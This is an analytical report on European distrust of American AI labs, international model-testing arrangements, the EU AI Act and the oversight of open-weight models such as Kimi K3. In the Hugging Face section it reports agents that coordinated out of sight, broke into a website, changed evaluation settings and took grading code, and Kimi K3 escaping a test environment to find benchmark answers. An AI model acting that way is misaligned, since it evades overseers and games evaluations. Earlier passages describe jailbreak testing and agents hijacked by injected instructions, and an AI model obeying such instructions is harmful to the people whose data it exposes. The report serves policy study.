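Distrust has most clearly affected purchases by a few European security and defence bodies. France's intelligence agency and Germany's military have decided against an American supplier, and the French armed forces have an agreement with a domestic one. Distrust is probably also one reason for Mistral's growth among private companies, but nobody has separated its effect from the appeal of running a model on one's own machines.

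In many other places, distrust has changed budgets and speeches more than use. Lecornu announced the DGSI's decision along with €655 million for AI up to 2030 and a shared assistant for state employees, which will use Mistral's models. The assistant could lead to a large switch away from ChatGPT if employees prefer it. Denmark, where people are the most willing to pay for European services, has set aside 80 million kroner over four years, less than €2 per inhabitant, to reduce its dependence on large technology companies.

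Some of the money governments commit to AI independence goes to American companies. According to Asplund, the beneficiaries of more than $100 billion in government commitments to sovereign AI include Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud and Microsoft products that work without a connection to Microsoft. Buying these products may give a government real control, but it still counts as growth for American technology.

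Ordinary users have changed least. In a survey of 1,004 people in Germany for the digital industry association Bitkom, 99% considered greater digital independence important, and 62% said they would accept short-term disadvantages to get it. But Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Desire for more software from Europe* reports that only 6% of respondents used a European AI application or chatbot, and 55% found switching to European providers too much trouble.

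Europeans are using AI more. In the Eurobarometer survey, about four in ten used generative AI at least once a week, and 69% of those users said their use had increased over the past year. Since so few Germans use European chatbots, much of the increase in Germany probably went to American ones. The survey predates the cut-off, but OpenAI's revenue has grown since. The Wall Street Journal put it at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, two and a half times the 2025 figure. The newspaper also reported that revenue had hardly changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly. Worldwide revenue can't show whether some European customers have left, but any who did were too few to stop OpenAI from growing over the year.

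## What happens to common safety standards

If more countries move to Mistral, Kimi or models of their own, their users will get AI from more developers, under more governments. Some people in AI policy fear this will weaken the safety standards countries now share. Others think those standards are already weak because they depend so much on a few American companies and one government.

### Suppliers, rules and testers

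People use "fragmentation" to mean a larger number of suppliers, different rules in different countries, or separate testing bodies that do not share access or accept each other's results. The number of suppliers can grow without causing the other two. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI and Google from the United States, Mistral from France, Aleph Alpha from Germany and Cohere from Canada among the signatories of the EU's voluntary code for AI models. A German ministry that replaced OpenAI with Mistral would still have a supplier that had signed the same commitments.

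Rules can also differ when the supplier is the same. Anthropic sells Claude in both the EU and the United States. EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risks those models pose, while the White House settled on a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Two governments with identical rules could still each insist on doing their own tests.

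### What countries share now

The closest thing to a common testing system is a network of government institutes that study advanced AI. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

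Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and finished their first guidance document, described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Much of the guidance is about making test results comparable. Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores because one gave it more time or better tools, so the document covers how to set up a test, score the answers and draw out the model's best performance. The guidance is only advisory, and the American member, CAISI, wrote in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as other members presumably do for their own.

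CAISI and the British institute do test models together. In July 2026 they examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released. In one test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

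Technical standards bodies work more slowly but include more countries. The International Organization for Standardization has a committee on AI in which both the United States and China take part, and in 2023 it published a standard for how organisations should manage their AI systems. European standards bodies are writing more detailed standards to support the EU AI Act. They have fallen behind, and the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI until the standards are ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

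Governments also share a summary of the evidence in the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report reviews research on what advanced AI can do and how to manage its risks, but preparing it does not involve inspecting unreleased models. Its second edition came out in February 2026. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, and the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026.

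The day before that meeting, the Dutch government published a call by 21 countries and the European Commission for compulsory testing of frontier models and perhaps an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 9 November, a smaller group issued a more detailed text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026). It commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a standard format for publishing results that aren't sensitive, and a public collection of testing methods. Nine governments signed, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, but not the United States or China. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

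The declaration has no deadlines or penalties, but it shows that American labs will join a common framework even when their government does not. They could honor that commitment only as long as the US government allowed it.

### Two countries test Fable 5

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it let the US government, the British institute and several private organisations try to get around the model's safeguards. Together with Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours looking mainly for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

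Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outside researchers competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The British institute also found none, but it made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. It was useful to learn this from people outside Anthropic before hundreds of millions of people could use the model. The British government also got an early look at a model that the country's banks and hospitals would soon have to deal with.

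The US order, issued three days after the release, made no exception for Britain. The letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern, so outside testers had no official finding to compare with their own. CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could find the same flaws. With a scale like this, American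 and British testers could have scored the jailbreak separately and seen whether they agreed.

An order of this kind can damage cooperation even if the testers work well together. A foreign institute assigns scarce experts to test a model, then finds that the US government can withdraw the model from the institute's country without consulting anyone there. The lab learns to satisfy the US government before it shares anything with other governments.

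Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said this was "Because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure US systems first.

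The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This limited the harm, and the joint work on Kimi K3, published six weeks after the June order, shows that the two institutes could still cooperate. But Britain had no legal right to the models, so it lost access because of a request and could regain it only because the White House changed its mind. On 13 October Britain renewed a partnership with Canada that includes exploring coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Canada can contribute experts, but it can't give Britain access to Claude.

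### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU put its requirements into law with the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act covers general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Mistral's models, which can do many different tasks. Wherever it is based, a developer that offers one in the EU must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

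Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test their models (including by attacking them as a hostile user would), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can put a model below that threshold in the same category if it judges the model capable enough.

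Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a data summary. They lose the exemption if the model has systemic risk.

Apertus is a useful example because its developers have published the necessary figures. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to run the token through the model, and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For the larger Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

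6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 63% of the threshold. A model with the same number of parameters would have crossed it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. Apertus therefore has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission decides otherwise, and its open release should qualify it for the exemption.

A country that adapts an existing model is even further from the threshold. By the same formula, training Llama on another 200 billion tokens to make SEA-LION took Singapore about 8.4 × 10²² operations, a little over 1% of Meta's original training run. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. SEA-LION is far below that level, so Singapore would not take on those duties if it offered the model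 in Europe.

Most national models would thus avoid the strictest duties, which is sensible while they are well behind the frontier. But the threshold is based on computation, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because a developer can distil abilities from a stronger model with much less computing power than developing them from scratch would take. The threshold also dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

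### The Code of Practice and its enforcement

The code of practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act.

The Commission lists 21 full signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are still missing from the current one. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them.

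The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In serious cases, it can have a model withdrawn from the European market. European users could lose an American model this way, but the Commission would have to act under a published law, and the developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

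So far the European Commission has mainly asked questions. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as "a first tool of choice". The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received one, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

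*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

Regulators will find it harder to check developers' answers. Several civil society groups and researchers warned EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, such as the computing power they used. One of those groups, Pour Demain, had recommended that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. A regulator with too few experts would have to accept much of what OpenAI or Mistral sends it without checking it.

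### Do governments protect their own developers?

People who think fragmentation lowers safety standards usually cite national favouritism first. In their view, a government that has paid for a national model wants it to succeed, so it is lenient with the developer, and other governments then relax their own rules to keep up.

There is some evidence from Europe that governments defend their own companies when safety standards are set. France and Germany pushed for a higher systemic-risk threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But Bengio and other experts, who had no national company to protect, also supported revising the threshold. The US administration defended its companies too, accusing the European Commission of forcing them to sign the EU code of practice, according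 to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

The evidence on the other side is also substantial. The US order against Anthropic, an American company, was the harshest action any Western government took against a model in 2026. Mistral signed the whole European code and has the same duties in the EU as OpenAI.

The temptation to be lenient will probably grow as governments buy shares in developers. The Commission enforces the AI Act against Mistral, in which its own fund has invested. South Korea, whose AI institute belongs to the international network, plans to take shares in the developer of its frontier model. Neither case shows that officials have been lenient, but outsiders would trust the regulators more easily if a different part of government held the shares, or if a foreign institute also tested the models.

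Competition can lower safety standards even when governments play no part. The Commission has warned that competition is pushing powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Both companies are in San Francisco, so national divisions can't explain why they stopped short, and they would still be rivals if every European customer returned to American models.

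### Is a second test wasted?

Another worry is that countries will repeat each other's tests when experts and time before a release are scarce. France's AI evaluation institute published advice for the Seoul meeting on what testers should prioritize when they can't do everything. The clearest waste is duplicate paperwork. A lab that has an incident may have to report it to the EU under the AI Act and also to the US government, since President Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. If their definitions differ, the lab's staff will write two reports about one event.

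Repeated testing is often worthwhile, as the British work on Fable 5 shows. Suppose, for illustration, that two teams each have a 60% chance of finding a serious weakness before release. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%, because both miss it only 16% of the time (40% × 40%). If the second team repeats the first team's tests, the chance stays close to 60%. Countries would gain most by agreeing on definitions and report formats while letting their testers try different attacks.

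### Do governments believe foreign results?

The third worry is that countries will give little weight to each other's findings. The 2026 quarrel between Washington and London is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The White House wanted to test new models first, and the official who defended the policy did not dispute the quality of the British tests. The report behind the June order came from Amazon, so foreign science was not the issue then either.

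Secrecy may be the greater obstacle. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The Kimi K3 results still came out in July, but they concern a Chinese model. A Danish ministry that depends on Claude would have more use for CAISI's results on Claude, which it can't judge unless they are published. Some secrecy is necessary, because a full account of a jailbreak would help attackers. Canada's institute therefore argues in its own paper for the network that testers should explain their aims and methods openly but hold back the dangerous details.

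Mistrust between the United States and China is much deeper, as their dispute over distillation shows. The two countries began a dialogue on AI in September, which might eventually let their testers compare methods.

### The case for several centres of expertise

Supporters of independent suppliers and institutes argue that the present arrangement is itself fragile. Leading labs voluntarily let the British institute test their models, and a White House request was enough to interrupt the testing. The draft scale for judging jailbreaks comes from Anthropic and other American companies, all of which have an interest in how governments react to jailbreaks. If a few firms write a standard and one government can overrule it, other countries can rely on it only while those firms and that government agree with them.

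Agreement also means more when each party could have disagreed. The US government competes with China, so foreign readers might have dismissed the claim that Kimi K3 was far behind American models if it had come from CAISI alone. The British institute's endorsement makes the result more believable, though Britain is a close American ally and a joint test with Singapore or Kenya would persuade more people. Building national models can help by training experts. Engineers who built Apertus know what a large training run involves and can judge a lab's account of its own run, whereas a ministry that has only bought chatbots would struggle to do so.

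Safety expertise is of limited use without access to the models. The British institute is among the best in the world, but it could not test Mythos 5.1 before release. An international body could help if its members gave it a right to see new models. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter to EU leaders includes a request that they support the board. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hopes that the new US Congress will be more open to talks on global rules, but she expects the talks to take time.

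For now, the EU has the strongest legal claim to access, because it can make testing a condition of selling in its market. It has not yet tried to use that power against a US order. If the US government again barred a lab from sharing a model with foreigners, the lab could not let the Commission's testers examine it and would probably have to keep it out of Europe.

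## Who can oversee models that anyone can run

The European Commission can make testing a condition of selling Claude in Europe because Anthropic has to keep running the model to sell it. But once Moonshot has published Kimi's weights, a copy on someone else's server, in Europe or elsewhere, works without the company, so an order to Moonshot doesn't affect that copy.

### Five points of control

Suppose a criminal wants a model's help to break into hospital networks. If the model is hosted, the developer or a regulator can get in the way at five points, and most of these change once the weights are public:

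| Point | Hosted model | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Testers look for dangerous abilities, and the developer can wait or add safeguards | The same, but this is the last chance to hold the model back |
| At sign-up | The provider can check who the customer is | No check on a download, though a company that rents out servers can check its customers |
| During use | The provider can monitor, filter and block requests | Only whoever runs the copy can do this |
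| After an incident | The provider has logs, can ban the user and can fix the weakness for everyone | Logs exist only if the operator kept them, and a fix reaches only those who install it |
| Recall | The provider can switch the model off | The developer can stop distributing the model but can't reach existing copies |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the loss of these options as permanent. When an honest user runs a model, most of the controls pass to that user. A hospital in Lyon that runs its own copy can log its doctors' requests, block some of them and turn the model off, and French regulators can inspect the hospital more easily than they can inspect Anthropic. Criminals have the same controls over the copies they run, but no reason to log or block their own requests.

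The safeguards inside the model don't help much either. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training adjusts the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Classifiers like the ones that guarded Claude Fable 5 are separate programs, so someone who downloads a model can run it without them. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, but a licence will not deter someone willing to attack a hospital.

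### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, and its 2025 tests of DeepSeek produced the most alarming results. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests in jailbreaking tests, against 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions that someone else had inserted into their tasks. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data.

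The 94% figure matters less than it seems for a model with public weights, because a determined attacker could remove the refusals anyway. Honest users should worry more about the hijacking result. For example, a hospital's agent that reads incoming email might follow an instruction hidden in a message and send patient notes to a stranger.

The evaluator, CAISI, belongs to a rival state, and the US government was open about its interest in the outcome. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A European who wanted to stop using Claude could also argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

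CAISI's later findings were less one-sided. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier but found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's safeguards and security "mixed" and rated its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The British institute also found the two models similar on its own short hacking tasks. Although Britain is a close US ally, its institute's agreement makes CAISI's rating harder to dismiss.

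The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 included 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. CAISI reports that K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. If K3 learned partly from American models that refuse to write attacks, it would have had few examples to copy.

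### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that anyone who downloads it has less to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this with models trained on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could help make weapons as well as medicines. The models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens.

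Safeguards that developers add after training rarely survive this kind of treatment. But 300 million tokens is tiny compared with the trillions in a full training run, and a well-funded state could use far more. A model that was never trained on a dangerous paper may also still be able to explain one that a user gives it.

Moonshot used a version of this approach on Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as training continued. It traced this to security texts in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

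It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
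| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |

Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one Kimi model to the next. The filtering reduced that increase by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

The timing of the filtering probably explains part of the difference from the biology experiment. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the filtering came too late to affect what K3 had learned in pretraining. Hacking is also hard to separate from programming. Working out why a program crashes is much of the work of exploiting the crash, whereas a model can help most doctors without knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

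These percentages are useful only for comparing models on this one test. K3 took control of a third of Moonshot's targets but none of the 41 in the joint test, where the software and the help it received were different.

The British institute AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro itself, and reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model attacked three new simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5. These networks had stronger defences than the earlier ones, and neither model completed the hardest. In June, the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5, but since November anyone with enough hardware has been able to run K3.1 Pro.

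Moonshot aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It kept to that aim, since the newest closed models are stronger than Mythos 5. But the rule still allows open models to become as dangerous as closed ones were a few months earlier.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known AI hacking incident of 2026 involved closed models running on their developer's own computers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face during a cyber security evaluation the company was running. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about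 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI had every control in the table above. It knew who was running the agents and could watch them and switch them off. These controls did not prevent the break-in, which is good evidence that a model isn't safe just because a large company holds the weights.

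Central control did help after the attack. METR could reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done, presumably because OpenAI had kept records and shared them. California also had an identifiable company to hold responsible. It sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). If an unknown group had done the same with a downloaded model, Hugging Face could have studied the traces on its own servers, but investigators would have had to find the attackers before they could read the agents' messages or sue anyone.

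Foreign regulators were in a much weaker position than California. Before the attack, they would have had no reason to know about the evaluation. In July, the European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those rules apply to models that a developer offers in the EU, so they may not cover one still being tested. If the agents had taken Europeans' personal data from Hugging Face, privacy regulators could have demanded a report on the breach. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and could fine it, but it has no practical way to stop an experiment on a computer in the United States.

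Open models can misbehave in tests too. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. Its goal looks much like that of OpenAI's agents. By the time the incident came to attention in August, Moonshot had published K3's weights, so it could not have made anyone install even a complete fix.

### Does distrust of American labs weaken oversight?

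The worry that the turn away from American providers will make AI harder to oversee depends on four claims:

1. Distrust spreads open-weight models.
2. Publishing weights removes most controls on their use.
3. Open models are capable enough for this to matter.
4. No other control makes up for the loss.

The claim about distrust is the weakest. Distrust has probably persuaded some ministries to run their own models, but the wider growth of Chinese open models owes more to quality and price. Fortune (2026) noted that K3 arrived as businesses around the world were questioning the cost of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. And a ministry that downloads Kimi doesn't give criminals any new access, because they can download it anyway. Distrust would increase misuse only if it led developers to publish dangerous models they would otherwise have kept closed.

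A government that wants independence may pay for open models or promise to buy services built on them. But the models governments have paid for so far, such as Apertus, are not the ones that worry security agencies. Moonshot would have reasons to publish Kimi even if everyone trusted the US government, since free weights also attract American start-ups.

Publishing weights removes most controls on people who want to misuse a model. The main control that remains is filtering the training data, but its effect on hacking has been modest.

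The claim about capability was doubtful a year ago and is now well supported, at least for hacking. The best evidence is the result that AISI, the British institute, got with K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model also scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broader combined index. However, simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-defended bank. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking tests, so the results are little evidence about biological weapons.

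Most national models are far from the frontier, which is a good argument against restricting Apertus or SEA-LION. A criminal has no use for a Swiss model like Apertus when Kimi is more capable and free. But this argument doesn't cover a government that relies on Kimi itself for its independence, or South Korea if it reaches the frontier and then publishes the weights.

The last claim, that nothing else makes up for the loss, is too strong. Outsiders can study an open model in ways that a hosted service rarely allows, and a team at the British institute does safety research that partly depends on access to weights. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital might use K3.1 Pro to find flaws in its ten-year-old booking software that no American lab had offered to look for.

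But attackers can use the same model on the same software. The hospital benefits only if it finds and fixes the software's flaws before attackers find them, and many hospitals are slow to install updates. Research on an open model will mostly improve later models, because nobody can force users of the current one to replace it. Open access therefore makes up for some of the lost oversight, but probably not enough for a model that can carry out attacks on its own.

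### What could still work

**Checks on hosts and computing providers** would restore some control at sign-up and during use. K3.1 Pro, like K3, needs at least eight large accelerators, so most users will rent them. Governments could require rental companies to verify large customers, keep records and cut off those who attack others. An operation with hundreds of agents, like the one at Hugging Face, would be fairly easy to notice.

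A single attacker would be much harder to spot. The British institute estimated that one attempt at its 32-step network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Rental companies will not investigate customers who spend so little. Monitoring by hosts also conflicts with privacy, because the confidential computing that would protect a hospital's patient notes from the host also stops the host from seeing whether another customer is planning an attack. Hosts could still check customers' identities and how much computing they use, and governments should probably ask no more of them for ordinary work.

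The biggest hosts are American, so rules that relied on them would bring back the dependence that foreign governments are trying to escape. A European government would do better to put the same duties on every host in its own territory.

**Staged release** lets outsiders test a hosted model before its weights are published, the only stage at which the developer can still withhold them. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their test results on 23 July, four days before that deadline, when Moonshot could still have decided not to release the weights. But the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the tests the institutes could run.

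Moonshot scheduled the release of K3.1 Pro's weights for twelve days after the model's launch. The British comparison with Mythos 5 came out about a month after that date. Two or three months of hosted-only access would have given testers time to finish and software companies time to fix flaws. The delay would hurt users who want an independent copy quickly, but a ministry that already has K3 can wait until January.

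Beijing could impose such a delay on Moonshot, while foreign governments can only ask for one. In October it proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to Baptista. If officials applied these rules to published weights, Beijing would decide which Chinese models the rest of the world could download, and foreign users would face much the same problem they had with Washington in June.

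The EU AI Act makes developers of the most advanced models report serious incidents. That works for OpenAI, which can see what its agents did, but Moonshot can't see what a copy of Kimi did in Copenhagen. Victims, hosts and organisations that run their own copies would have to report instead, in a format that authorities in other countries can use. NIST has published practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating very advanced AI, which could help labs, but a Danish hospital needs a form it can fill in during an emergency. Such reports can't stop the first attack, but they could warn other hospitals within hours.

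Open weights have a clear advantage in shared testing. In September a White House request was enough to put British tests of new American models in doubt. Such a request can't cut off access to a model that the institute has already downloaded. Institutes that distrust each other can download the same file, compare a short digital fingerprint to confirm that their copies are identical, and run the same tests on their own machines. If a Chinese institute thought CAISI had treated DeepSeek unfairly, it could repeat the test and publish its own scores, provided CAISI had released enough of it.

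Staged release and shared testing would work best together, because they can still influence what a developer publishes. Moonshot could give institutes in Britain, the United States, China and perhaps Singapore the finished weights under secure conditions a couple of months before publishing them. It would have to trust the institutes not to leak or copy the model, which would be hard for a Chinese company that the US government accuses of industrial-scale distillation. It might be easier to start with an institute in a country that has no leading lab.
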